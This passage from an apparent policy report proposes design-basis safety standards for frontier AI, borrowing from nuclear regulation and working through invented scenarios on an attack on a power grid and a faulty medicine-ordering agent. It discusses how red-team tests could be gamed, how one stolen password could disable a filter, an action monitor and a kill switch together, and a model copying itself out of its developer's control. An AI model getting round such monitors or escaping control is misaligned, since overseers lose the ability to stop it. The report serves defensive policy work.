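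The third step is the easiest to abuse. GAO's *Nuclear Power Plants* (2006), a review by Congress's audit agency, found the NRC's process generally logical. But the staff had removed certain weapons from their draft after the industry objected to them, and the commissioners then removed two more that the staff thought attackers could plausibly use. NRC officials said the staff's changes came from further analysis of intelligence. GAO responded that the process made it look as if the industry had decided what it could afford to defend against. The commissioners had no written criteria for what was reasonable, so nobody could check their decisions. An AI regulator could avoid both problems by having one group assess the threat before any company sees the draft, and by publishing the reasons for any later reduction.

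### RAND's classes of attacker

The nearest equivalent for AI is *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the research organization RAND. It covers the theft of a model's weights, the numbers learned in training. A thief could use them to run the model without the developer's safeguards. RAND sorts operations into five classes of "operational capacity", or OC. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) reproduces the definitions.

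| Class | People | Time | Budget | Starting position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | One person with limited security expertise | Several days | Up to $1,000 | No infrastructure or access |
| OC2 | One broadly capable person | Several weeks | Up to $10,000 | Personal hacking infrastructure |
| OC3 | Ten experienced professionals | Several months | Up to $1 million | Major hacking infrastructure |
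| OC4 | 100 people from several professions | A year | Up to $10 million | State resources, such as legal cover |
| OC5 | 1,000 people with skills years ahead of public knowledge | Years | Up to $1 billion | State access built up over decades |

OC3 also includes insiders, who have fewer resources than criminal groups but much better access. RAND put the two together because defending against either takes a similar investment, though some of the measures differ.

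RAND acknowledges that a single scale simplifies attackers who differ in many ways. The steps are also uneven, since the budget rises tenfold from OC1 to OC2 and a hundredfold from OC2 to OC3. The classes rank attackers but don't measure the load on a safeguard.

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues have already applied the classes to the theft of research ideas, and Murray and colleagues suggest using them to describe the criminals in their cyberattack scenarios. The *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026) sets requirements for AI systems that could plausibly stop an OC5 operation.

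Brass-Gershovich and colleagues think companies could probably defend their ideas against OC3 while working much as they do now. Defences against OC4 and OC5 would change how a company operates, and some might require the government's help. A regulator could therefore make developers responsible for defending against classes up to OC3 and leave higher classes to the state, much as the NRC leaves air attacks to the military. This criterion would be clear, but it is based on what companies can manage and does not ensure that the remaining risk is acceptable.

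Passing a test against a strong attacker doesn't guarantee safety against a weak one. The experts whom Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consulted thought even OC1 attackers could exploit exposed passwords, badly configured systems and careless former employees. These attacks rely more on the defender's mistakes than on the attacker's skill, so a test team that focuses on sophisticated methods might never try them.

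### Four ways to state severity

Attacker class is one of at least four quantities that could serve as the severity measure.

| Measure | What it captures | How a developer could game it |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker's skill, resources and months of access | How hard someone can try | Hire a team of the right size but the wrong experience |
| Volume of use | Rare failures that appear only after many attempts | Run many near-copies of the same request |
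| Length of unsupervised operation | Harm that builds up before anyone notices | Have staff approve actions without reading them |
| Number of safeguards assumed to have failed | How much the system depends on each defence | Split one filter into three and switch off one part |

RAND's definitions describe human labour, but one person directing a team of AI agents might accomplish in days what ten professionals once did in months. If the regulator fixes only the number of people, the test will become harder as AI improves, without anyone deciding that it should. The standard therefore has to specify the attackers' AI tools and how much computing power they can use.

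The number of attempts matters because attackers can try again. If each attempt to get past a filter has a 1-in-10,000 chance of success, an attacker has about a 1% chance of succeeding at least once in 100 attempts and a 63% chance in 10,000. But the number of attempts alone doesn't show whether the attacker is a curious teenager or a criminal group with a plan.

Hours are a poor measure of unsupervised operation. A model that takes ten actions a minute takes 600 in an hour, and a faster successor might take 6,000. Measuring the number of actions, or the money and equipment the model can control, would put both models on the same scale.

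Assuming that safeguards have failed is an old practice in aviation. Bloomfield and Rushby state the rule that no single fault in a civil aircraft may lead to a catastrophic failure. For an AI model, testers should choose which safeguard to switch off. They should treat safeguards that share a weakness as one, because two filters that rely on the same model, for example, might miss the same attack.

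The measures also work in combination. Skill and failed safeguards suit an attack, while volume and unsupervised operation suit an accident.

### Whether one scenario can stand for many

A design-basis threat can cover many scenarios because it fixes the attackers' resources and lets them choose their tactics. In the NRC's mock attacks, the attackers study the plant's defences before deciding whether to split up. The NRC notes that several groups aren't always more dangerous than one. If the rule had fixed the number of groups, a plant could have prepared for the wrong attack.

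One threat can't represent different kinds of harm, however. A model that refuses to help with a cyberattack may still help with a biological weapon, because the two involve different knowledge and probably different safeguards. The IAEA lets governments define separate threats for theft and sabotage and for different kinds of sites. An AI regulator would need at least one threat for each kind of catastrophe in the law.

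A second scenario of the same kind can reveal a local weakness, as the supplemental storm did for power grids. Suppose a model's safeguards stop 99.9% of attacks from ordinary accounts. The 1% of accounts that belong to approved security researchers have looser filters, which stop only 80%. If attacks are spread evenly across all accounts, the safeguards stop 99.7% overall, and this average doesn't show the weakness in the approved accounts. Attackers would try to get those accounts, so a second scenario could start with an attacker already controlling one.

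### An illustrative attack on a region's electricity

Suppose a regulator wants to prevent criminals from using a frontier AI model to cut off a region's electricity. All the figures below are invented to show how the parts fit together.

| Part | Illustrative choice |
|---|---|
| Harm | One million people without electricity for more than 24 hours |
| Severity measure | The attackers' number, skill, time, money, access and AI tools |
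| Reference level | Ten experienced professionals with three months, $1 million and ordinary accounts on the model, roughly OC3 |
| Description of the event | The attackers choose their tactics against a replica of a typical utility's network, with one of the developer's safeguards switched off |
| Performance test | No team gains the ability to cut off supply, and the yearly chance of the harm is below 1 in 10,000 |
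| Margin and revision | The calculation uses a 95% upper limit instead of a best estimate; the developer repeats the test for each major new model |

The developer pays for 30 exercises by separate teams, and every team fails. If the exercises are independent and equally difficult, the 95% upper limit on an attack's chance of success is 1 − 0.05^(1/30), or about 9.5%. (The 3/n rule gives 10%, which is slightly too high for so few trials.)

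A successful attacker would still have to get past the utility's remaining barriers. Its staff might notice the intrusion, switch to manual control or restore supply within a day. Suppose these barriers fail 1% of the time, and that criminals at the reference level make two attempts a year. The upper limit on the yearly chance of the harm is then:

2 × 0.095 × 0.01 = 0.0019, or about 1 in 530

This is 19 times the target, so the developer has not shown that the model meets the standard. The true risk could be far lower. A tester with no earlier opinion would put the next team's chance of success at 1 in 32, which gives a yearly risk of about 1 in 1,600, still six times the target.

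The same 30 exercises would be enough to meet a worst-case standard, which would require only that the specified attackers fail. Nuclear plants face this kind of standard. They must defeat the design-basis threat with "high assurance" but have no yearly probability target. Whether the company could release the model would therefore depend on which kind of standard the regulator chose.

If one of the 30 teams had succeeded, the upper limit would have risen from 9.5% to 14.9%. The regulator would then have needed comparison teams working without the model, because ten professionals might have succeeded anyway.

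### Closing the gap

The developer could close the gap by improving any one of the figures in the calculation, or by adding another barrier.

| Change | What the developer would have to show |
|---|---|
| More exercises | 598 in total, all without a success |
| Better remaining barriers | They fail at most once in 1,900 attacks, instead of once in 100 |
| A new independent barrier | It fails against at most one in 19 of the attacks that get past the model's safeguards |
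| Fewer attempts | About one every nine and a half years, instead of two a year |

More exercises would be very expensive. If each exercise takes ten people three months, the first 30 would take 75 person-years and up to $30 million. All 598 would take about 1,500 person-years and nearly $600 million. At OC4, 30 exercises would take 3,000 person-years and up to $300 million. A regulator who raises the reference level to a more capable attacker may therefore end up with weaker statistical evidence, because developers and regulators could afford fewer exercises.

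A new barrier's reliability looks much easier to prove. The developer might, for example, arrange for a second person at the utility to confirm any command that would cut off a large area. Testers could start each trial with the attacker already past everything else, which would take days instead of months. They would need 56 trials without a failure to show, with 95% confidence, that the barrier fails no more than once in 19 attacks.

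When the developer multiplies two upper limits, each has up to a 5% chance of being too low, so the chance that at least one is too low could be almost 10%. To keep that chance to 5%, the developer could use a 97.5% confidence limit for each. The limit from the first 30 exercises would then rise to 11.6%, and the new barrier would need 84 trials instead of 56, still far fewer than the extra 568 full exercises.

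The calculation also treats the 1% failure rate and the two attempts a year as known. Verifying the 1% would take about 300 trials of the remaining barriers, even if they never failed. The number of attempts is harder to establish, and a developer shouldn't be able to pass by assuming that few people will try. The regulator could set this figure for every company, using intelligence that the companies don't have.

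### An accident that happens everywhere at once

In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, by Microsoft's estimate. Bloomfield and Rushby cite it as a reason to examine how AI companies distribute updates as well as what their models can do.

In another invented scenario, 10,000 hospitals and pharmacies use the same AI agent to order medicines. After an update, the agent wrongly treats valid orders as duplicates and cancels them. The harm to prevent is a shortage of essential medicines that kills more than 50 people.

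The error is more dangerous because the sites share a model. Suppose each of the 10,000 sites has a 1-in-1,000 chance a year of such an error. If the errors were independent, about ten sites would have one each year, and their neighbours could help. If a single flaw causes them all, there is a 1-in-1,000 chance each year that all the sites will fail together. The average is ten site failures a year in both cases, but only the second could cause a catastrophe. For the same reason, 10,000 copies that work perfectly provide much less evidence of safety than 10,000 independent systems would.

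The severity measure changes from the attackers' resources to the number of sites affected and the number of wrong actions the agent takes before someone stops it. If each agent cancels ten orders a minute, 10,000 agents cancel 100,000 a minute. The reference level might be a 30-minute error at every site, which would cancel three million orders.

The regulator could assume that the error has occurred, as nuclear regulators assume a broken pipe, and require the developer to contain it. The scenario does not need to include an attacker. The performance test might require automatic monitoring to stop the agent within 30 minutes and staff to restore the cancelled orders before patients run out of medicine.

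Releasing each update to 1% of sites first would cut cancelled orders to 30,000 if the fault appeared immediately. It would not help if the fault stayed dormant until a particular date and then appeared at every site. The standard's scenario should therefore include a delayed fault.

Accident drills are easier to repeat than simulated attacks, and accidents don't adapt to the drills as attackers can. Suppose the developer releases 50 updates a year and each has a 1-in-10,000 chance of containing such an error. An error would occur about once in 200 years, so containment could fail one time in 50 and the developer would still meet a target of a 1-in-10,000 chance of an uncontained error each year. The developer could demonstrate that level of containment with 149 varied drills without a failure, but confirming the error rate would take about 30,000 error-free updates. If the regulator instead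 assumed one serious error every year, the developer would need about 30,000 drills without a failure.

### Presenting the result as a safety case

The developer has to explain how these figures add up to an acceptable risk. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) recommends doing this with a safety case. This is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough in a particular setting. The nuclear power and aviation industries already use safety cases. The developer writes the case, someone else reviews it, and a regulator or company board decides whether to accept it. Reviewers start by assuming that the system is unsafe.

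A safety case has four components, which would look like this for the attack on the electricity supply:

- **Scope:** one version of the model, with stated safeguards and types of account, against attackers up to the reference level.
- **Objective:** a yearly chance below 1 in 10,000 that such an attack will cause the defined outage.
- **Argument:** few attackers will try, the safeguards will stop most of them, and the remaining barriers will stop almost all the rest.
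- **Evidence:** the results of the exercises and barrier trials, the regulator's figure for attempts, and the reasons for thinking that the barriers fail independently.

A reviewer would have to reject a case based on only the first 30 exercises, because the argument supports a limit of 1 in 530. The document would at least show which figure the developer needed to improve. It would also have to justify the scenario. Buhl and colleagues point out that a developer must explain why following its own safety framework keeps the risk acceptable, not just show that it followed the framework.

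Their own example defines a risk as unacceptable if an event that kills at least 1,000 people has a chance of 1 in 10 million or more of happening each year. If the electricity scenario had this target and nothing else changed, the developer would need about 600,000 exercises. A safety case for such a low risk would have to rely mainly on other evidence, such as proof that the model lacks the necessary ability or that several barriers are independent.

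Murray and colleagues note that high confidence in the conclusion of a long argument requires extremely high confidence in every claim supporting it. If a case depends on ten independent claims and a reviewer is 95% sure of each, the chance that all ten are true is only about 60%.

Critics say that safety cases can give a false sense of assurance because good ones are difficult to write and review. Buhl and colleagues acknowledge that there is little direct evidence that safety cases work, although most practitioners consider them effective. The criticism is more serious for AI because qualified reviewers are scarce, and a company could submit hundreds of pages that no regulator had the staff to challenge.

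### Training to the test

Critics of a fixed scenario can argue that developers will learn to pass the test without making their models safer. During one of the three nuclear plant inspections that GAO staff observed, information about a planned mock attack may have leaked and helped the guards perform better. One possible leak doesn't show how common the problem is, but an AI developer could take even more advantage of one by training a model on thousands of variations of the exercise.

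The regulator could publish the attackers' resources and keep their tactics secret. A developer that trained its safeguards to stop any ten professionals with three months and $1 million would be doing what the standard intended. Independent teams, not selected by the developer, should choose the tactics. The regulator could also mix old exercises with new ones. If the safeguards stopped all 30 attacks from old exercises but only 24 of 30 new ones, the difference would suggest that the developer had trained them to stop those specific attacks.

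Outsiders can't judge a test that is kept secret. The NRC had this problem after 2001, when it could not publish the details that might have eased public doubts about its new design-basis threat. An AI regulator could reduce the problem by publishing each exercise after retiring it.

### Failures that nobody listed

The stronger objection is that the standard may leave out the worst failure. Bloomfield and Rushby report that no accident involving a modern aircraft has resulted from a failure to check that the system met its safety requirements. The accidents all came from flaws in the requirements themselves, usually because engineers had missed or misjudged a hazard. In the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes, for example, the designers had not dealt with the danger of one faulty sensor. If AI follows the same pattern, developers could pass the specified tests and still have a catastrophe.

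Letting the attacking teams choose their tactics helps, because they may find a route the regulator never considered. Switching off a safeguard also helps, because it tests whether the remaining defences work regardless of how the first one failed. But the teams will look only for ways to cause the harm they are assigned. A team that spends three months trying to cut off electricity is unlikely to discover that the same model can disrupt the supply of medicines.

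Bloomfield and Rushby recommend another protection, a simple guard outside the system that keeps it within safe limits. A reactor's protection system can shut it down when the temperature or pressure leaves the safe range, even if nobody knows why. Separate software could stop the medicine-ordering agent after 100 cancellations in an hour, whether they came from a bad update, an attacker or something nobody had thought of. This check would not stop an agent that ordered the wrong medicines.

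## Margins, events beyond the design basis and revision

The builders of the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant, on Japan's Pacific coast, designed it for a tsunami 3.1 metres high. In 2002 and again in 2009, the operator, Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO), raised its estimate of the worst tsunami the site could face. Between those dates, TEPCO made a trial calculation in which water reached 15.7 metres at one end of the site. On 11 March 2011, a wave of about 13 metres struck the plant, and three of its reactors melted down over the next three days.

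### How TEPCO chose its tsunami

TEPCO took the original figure from the 1960 Chilean earthquake, whose tsunami crossed the Pacific and reached 3.1 metres at a port 50 km from the site. According to the IAEA's *The Fukushima Daiichi Accident*, engineers in other countries usually made up for a short record by increasing the size of the largest recorded earthquake and assuming it could happen closer to the plant, but Japanese engineers did not. TEPCO also dug the ground, which stood 30 to 35 metres above the sea, down to 10 metres for the first four reactors, mainly because pumping seawater up to a lower site cost less.

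| Year | Basis of the estimate | Height (metres) | TEPCO's response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1966 | Tsunami from Chile, 1960 | 3.1 | Original design |
| 2002 | New method from Japan's civil engineering society | 5.7 | Raised the seawater pumps |
| 2008 | Trial: magnitude 8.2 earthquake off Fukushima | 8.4–10.2 at the shore, up to 15.7 on land | Asked for more study |
| 2008 | Trial: a tsunami known to have struck in the year 869 | 8.7–9.2 | Asked for more study |
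| 2009 | The 2002 method with new seabed and tide data | 6.1 | Raised the pumps again |

For the 2002 estimate, TEPCO simulated 145 tsunamis. The society's method fixed the places where earthquakes could start, and it included none on the stretch of ocean trench facing the plant, because nobody had recorded a large one there. Running more simulations with the same method could not have revealed the danger from an earthquake on that stretch. In 2008, TEPCO recalculated using a government research body's view that a magnitude 8.2 earthquake could happen anywhere along the trench, and the estimate rose sharply.

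TEPCO had reasons for waiting. Neither the engineering society nor the government's disaster planners assumed a large earthquake off Fukushima, and geologists were still unsure where the earthquake of 869 had started. The company asked the society for a review, which was expected to take about three years. The US National Research Council's *Lessons Learned from the Fukushima Nuclear Accident* (2014) found the lack of urgency puzzling, since TEPCO had acted promptly on new information about shaking. A higher sea wall would have been a large project, but the company could have sealed doorways, moved batteries and switches upstairs or kept spare equipment on higher ground. The council conceded that these steps might not have been enough.

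The regulator never formally reviewed TEPCO's new estimates, and by Japanese accounts it had no authority to change a plant's design basis. On the day of the disaster, the design-basis tsunami in the plant's licence was still 3.1 metres.

### The cliff edge

The earthquake cut the plant's outside power, and the emergency diesel generators started as intended. About 50 minutes later, the largest wave flooded the ground around the first four reactors to a depth of up to 5.5 metres. Water entered the basements through doors, air intakes and hatches. It ruined pumps and switchgear, along with both the generators and the batteries, which were supposed to back each other up. The operators lost most of their power and their means of carrying heat away to the sea.

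Engineers use the term "cliff edge" for a point where a slightly more severe event causes much greater harm. Shaking beyond the design level did not have this effect at Fukushima. Reactor 2 experienced 0.56 g in one direction, about a quarter more than the 0.45 g in its latest design calculations, and TEPCO concluded that the major safety equipment still worked, although the tsunami arrived before workers could finish checking. Flooding is different because water that rises just above the bottom of a doorway can fill a room that would otherwise have stayed dry.

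A probabilistic standard might not have helped. In 2006, TEPCO made a trial estimate that a tsunami would exceed 10 metres at the site once every 100,000 to one million years. By that estimate, the chance of such a wave in the next five years was at most 1 in 20,000.

The Onagawa plant, farther north, was closer to the earthquake and met a wave of about the same height. In 1970 its operator had originally estimated a wave of only 2 to 3 metres, but it built the plant 14.8 metres above the sea. The forecast was similarly poor, but the margin was much larger. The plant needed almost all of that margin, because the ground nearby sank by more than a metre during the earthquake. One of its outside power lines also survived.

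Having different kinds of safeguards helped at Fukushima Daiichi. One backup generator at reactor 6 was cooled by air instead of seawater, and the flood damaged neither the generator nor its switchgear. It supplied power to reactors 5 and 6 until both were safely shut down.

### The American rule for events beyond the design basis

The NRC set up a task force within weeks of the Fukushima accident. Miller, Cubbage and colleagues (2011), in *The Near-Term Task Force Review of Insights from the Fukushima Dai-ichi Accident*, concluded that a similar accident was unlikely in the United States but that American rules had become a "patchwork". Regulators checked design-basis events closely but left much of the preparation for worse accidents to voluntary industry programmes, which inspectors could not enforce. Miller and colleagues called the NRC's approach "incomplete without a strong program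 for dealing with the unexpected". One danger of design-basis regulation is that regulators choose the wrong event. The Center for Progressive Reform draws a second criticism from the report, that plants that meet the standard have little reason to plan for anything worse.

The NRC's *Mitigation of Beyond-Design-Basis Events* (2019) made part of their advice a permanent rule. The current text, in the Code of Federal Regulations' *Mitigation of beyond-design-basis events*, requires operators to assume that a natural disaster has cut off all alternating-current power and the plant's normal means of removing heat. They must have a way to keep the fuel cool and the containment working, with help from outside the site if necessary. The rule does not specify a larger flood or earthquake, so operators can prepare without knowing which disaster will cause the loss.

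The rule requires operators to protect emergency equipment only against hazards as severe as those in the plant's original design basis, a weakness that Fukushima should have made obvious. If a plant was designed for a 10-foot flood and newer science suggests 14 feet, the larger flood could destroy both the permanent and the emergency equipment. NRC staff had proposed requirements based on the newer hazard estimates. Morgan Lewis' *Commissioners Disagree on Final Rulemaking in Response to Fukushima Accident* (2019) reports that three of the five commissioners rejected them because, in their view, the staff had not properly applied the limits on imposing new requirements on existing plants. The NRC instead dealt with the newer estimates plant by plant. The commissioners also removed the requirement for drills, according to the NRC's *MBDBE final rule Regulatory Analysis*, although the agency's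 guidance still covers them.

### Fourteen years of earthquake reviews

The NRC had begun one of those reviews before Fukushima. In the early 2000s, companies applying to build new reactors submitted updated earthquake models, and the results were worse than expected for existing plants in the central and eastern United States. The agency had taken its reference probability of 1 in 100,000 a year from 29 of those plants, and the NRC's *Implications of Updated Probabilistic Seismic Hazard Estimates* puts their revised figure at 6 or 7 in 100,000. The increase came mainly from new models of how the ground moves, not from any change to the plants.

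In June 2005, the staff opened a formal review, Generic Issue 199. They took until early 2008 to decide that the problem deserved a full assessment and until August 2010 to complete it. They estimated that the yearly chance of an earthquake damaging the core was no more than 1 in 10,000 at any of the 96 reactors, so they saw no immediate danger. But at some reactors, the estimated risk had risen enough to justify considering improvements. For many plants, the staff did not know how much shaking beyond the design level the equipment could survive, so they could not identify which parts to strengthen.

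The Fukushima accident happened six months later, and the NRC made the review part of its response. In March 2012, it told every plant to recalculate its earthquake hazard. It eventually required 18 sites to carry out full earthquake risk assessments, with the last due in December 2019, more than 14 years after the review began.

Before those assessments were complete, the NRC required 34 sites to make a faster check of the equipment most important for protecting the core, and 15 plants made changes as a result, all by June 2018. TEPCO had no equivalent step between doing nothing and completing a full study. The NRC's *Backgrounder on Seismic Reviews at U.S. Nuclear Power Plants* describes a standing process for new information about natural hazards, which the agency was using in January 2025 to examine another new ground-motion model.

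### When an AI failure exceeds its scenario

The electricity scenario switched off one of the developer's safeguards. A regulator could adapt the American rule for AI by telling the developer to assume that all its safeguards had failed and show how it would still limit the harm.

Regulators should also look for cliff edges, where safeguards fail abruptly once a threat slightly exceeds the standard. European utilities check that a plant could survive 1.4 times its design earthquake, and the NRC uses a factor of 1.67. An attacker's skill can't be scaled that precisely, but testers could run a few exercises slightly above the reference level. Suppose all 30 teams of ten professionals fail against the safeguards in the electricity scenario. The regulator then pays for ten more exercises, each with a team of 15 working for five months. If two of these teams succeed, the safeguards probably weaken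 gradually, but if nine succeed, there is a cliff edge just beyond the standard.

The next task is to find AI's equivalent of the flooded basement, a single failure that disables several safeguards at once. A company might rely on a filter, a monitor that reads the model's actions, and a switch that stops the model, but an attacker who steals one administrator's password could disable all three. The switch would be more useful if it ran on a separate system and needed a different password, held by different people.

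A developer can withdraw a model that runs on the developer's computers. In the medicine-ordering example, each hour of delay in withdrawing the faulty agent would add six million cancelled orders. But withdrawing it would leave all 10,000 hospitals and pharmacies without their ordering system at once, so they need a backup way to order and practice in using it. An older version of the model might serve as the backup, unless it has the same fault.

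Withdrawing a model does not work once other people have copies, whether the developer published it or someone stole it. A standard for published models would have to rely more on testing before release and on society's defences, such as stockpiled medicines and power networks that staff can run by hand.

Mengesha (2026) argues in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* that AI companies' safety policies concentrate on preventing failures and neglect how different organizations would respond together afterwards. Although the policies have clear internal triggers for stronger safeguards, they have no plan for an ambiguous case such as a model that copies itself out of its developer's control but cannot improve itself further. Mengesha points to arrangements in other fields, including a common scale for describing nuclear incidents and international health rules that require governments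 to report certain outbreaks within a fixed time.

Mengesha proposes a registry of response plans. A public authority would write scenarios, and AI companies, cloud providers, infrastructure operators and government agencies would each file a plan stating what would make them act, what they would do and what resources they had set aside. The authority would compare the plans and might discover, for example, that a developer expects a cloud provider to shut down a stolen model at once, while the provider intends to wait for a court order. Companies could also post bonds that they would lose if they failed to act as promised.

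The proposal is untested, and Mengesha acknowledges that companies might resist it because they would bear the cost of preparing while everyone shared the benefit, and because vague plans leave them more freedom. A registry would also cover only the scenarios its writers thought of. The NRC's approach would help here too, since an operator can plan for the loss of its payment system or control room without knowing which AI failure will cause it.

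### When to revise an AI standard

American utilities must reassess their grids against the benchmark storms at least every five years. That interval is reasonable because the hazard from the sun changes little in five years, so each review mostly improves the estimate of it.

AI models change much faster. Epoch AI, a research group, combines many tests of ability into a single scale called the Epoch Capabilities Index. In September 2026, Epoch AI found that the best score had risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. *The Epoch Brief - November 11, 2026* then reported a record of 174 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, five points above the previous best. At 14 points a year, a regulator who reviewed a standard every five years would miss a rise of 70 points, 14 times the size of that increase. Reviewing the standard after every five-point rise would mean doing so about every four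 months. The index measures ability, not danger, so a five-point rise might matter a great deal for one kind of attack and hardly at all for another.

A fixed date is only one possible trigger for a review.

| Trigger | What it would catch | What it could miss |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed date | Gradual changes that nobody reports | Anything urgent between reviews |
| New model | A jump in ability | New tools or uses for an old model, or many small updates |
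| Incident | A danger that nobody had listed | Dangers that have not yet caused a visible failure |
| Failed forecast | A wrong assumption, possibly before anyone is hurt | Anything that nobody tried to forecast |

The NRC's task force wanted plants to re-evaluate their earthquake and flood protection every ten years, according to World Nuclear News' *Task force reports on US plant safety*. With a fixed schedule, a review can start without anyone having to admit a problem. For AI, a schedule works best as a backstop, with a review at least once a year even if nothing else has prompted one.

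To use forecasts as triggers, the regulator has to write down what it expects. In the electricity scenario, it assumed two serious attempts a year, which gave an upper limit on the yearly risk of 1 in 530. If intelligence agencies counted six attempts in one year, the same calculation would give a limit of about 1 in 175. If the true average were two, six or more attempts would happen by chance in only about one year in 60, so the regulator would have good reason to reopen the standard.

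Forecasts about AI can be wrong by wide margins. Benjamin Todd, a writer who had expected faster progress than most people, predicted that models would score 32% on the mathematics test FrontierMath by the end of 2026. They had reached 94% by September, as he reported in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026). A standard based on his forecast would have been out of date months before its first annual review.

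A review can take years, as TEPCO's three-year study did, so the standard should also specify what the developer must do in the meantime. For instance, a regulator might require a developer to restrict the riskiest uses of a model within two weeks, unless the developer can show that the new information doesn't affect the safety case.

### Who sets the standard and who checks it

Companies usually know most about the systems a standard covers, so regulators often let them write much of it. After Fukushima, nuclear plants regulated by the NRC followed EPRI's *Seismic Evaluation Guidance* (2012) when they recalculated their earthquake hazards. The guidance's principal investigators came from engineering consultancies, electricity companies and the nuclear industry's trade association. They understood the plants, but some worked for companies that would have to pay for any extra analysis the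 guidance required. NRC staff commented on the work in public meetings. The agency then endorsed the result and decided which plants had to do more. The Japanese utilities also used an expert body's method, but their regulator did not review the results.

An outside regulator needs the power to order changes. FERC could make NERC define a second benchmark storm and require repairs. Under Anthropic's draft bill, the government would have to persuade a court before it could block a model. A regulator that has legal power may still not use it, as the NRC commissioners' vote on newer hazard estimates shows.

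Publishing data lets other people check the regulator as well as the company. A developer could release the results of its exercises and the assumptions behind its risk calculation without revealing attack methods. Anyone could then check whether the evidence supported the limit the developer claimed.

Some AI companies have let evaluators work inside them. In October 2026, Anthropic gave six staff from METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, access similar to its own employees'. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) compares them to the examiners who work inside large banks. The company can't veto METR's reports but can require narrow redactions. In November, OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. According to OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026), each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently,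 but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays in publication.

These evaluators can find problems that outsiders couldn't see. Unlike bank examiners, they don't work for a government agency that can order a company to change. OpenAI's agreements also give the company a say in what the evaluators examine, so a report that finds no problems might mean only that the problems were in something they didn't examine.

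Evaluators also depend on employees who will speak frankly. In October 2026, OpenAI fired three safety researchers, saying that they had broken its policies on sensitive information. The Associated Press reported in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) that the researchers dispute this, and that one was told the problem was how they had communicated with the evaluator METR. OpenAI says the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". Employees who believe the researchers' account may be less willing to talk to an evaluator, whether or not the account is right.

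Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, has proposed giving the job to the government. *The Frontier Scenario*, its fictional account of how the plan might work, places 10 to 12 federal examiners in a company permanently. A separate federal team tests each new model and has 30 days to report. In the story, the testers find that a model has crossed a threshold the company thought it had stayed below, and the company must stop using the model internally until it has added safeguards. The regulator then raises its minimum testing standard for everyone. The story isn't evidence that the plan would work, but the division of labour is sensible, because examiners who spend years in one company may adopt its views and testers who visit every company are less likely to.

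Waiting periods would give any of these evaluators time to work before a company used a new model to help build a stronger one. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, suggested that the law require a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days when the new model is much stronger. Anthropic is trying a 14-day wait before it uses each new frontier model for capabilities research. Fourteen days would be enough to repeat automated tests and investigate surprising results, but not nearly enough for the three-month exercises in the electricity scenario. Even 90 days would be enough for those only if all 30 teams worked at the same time.
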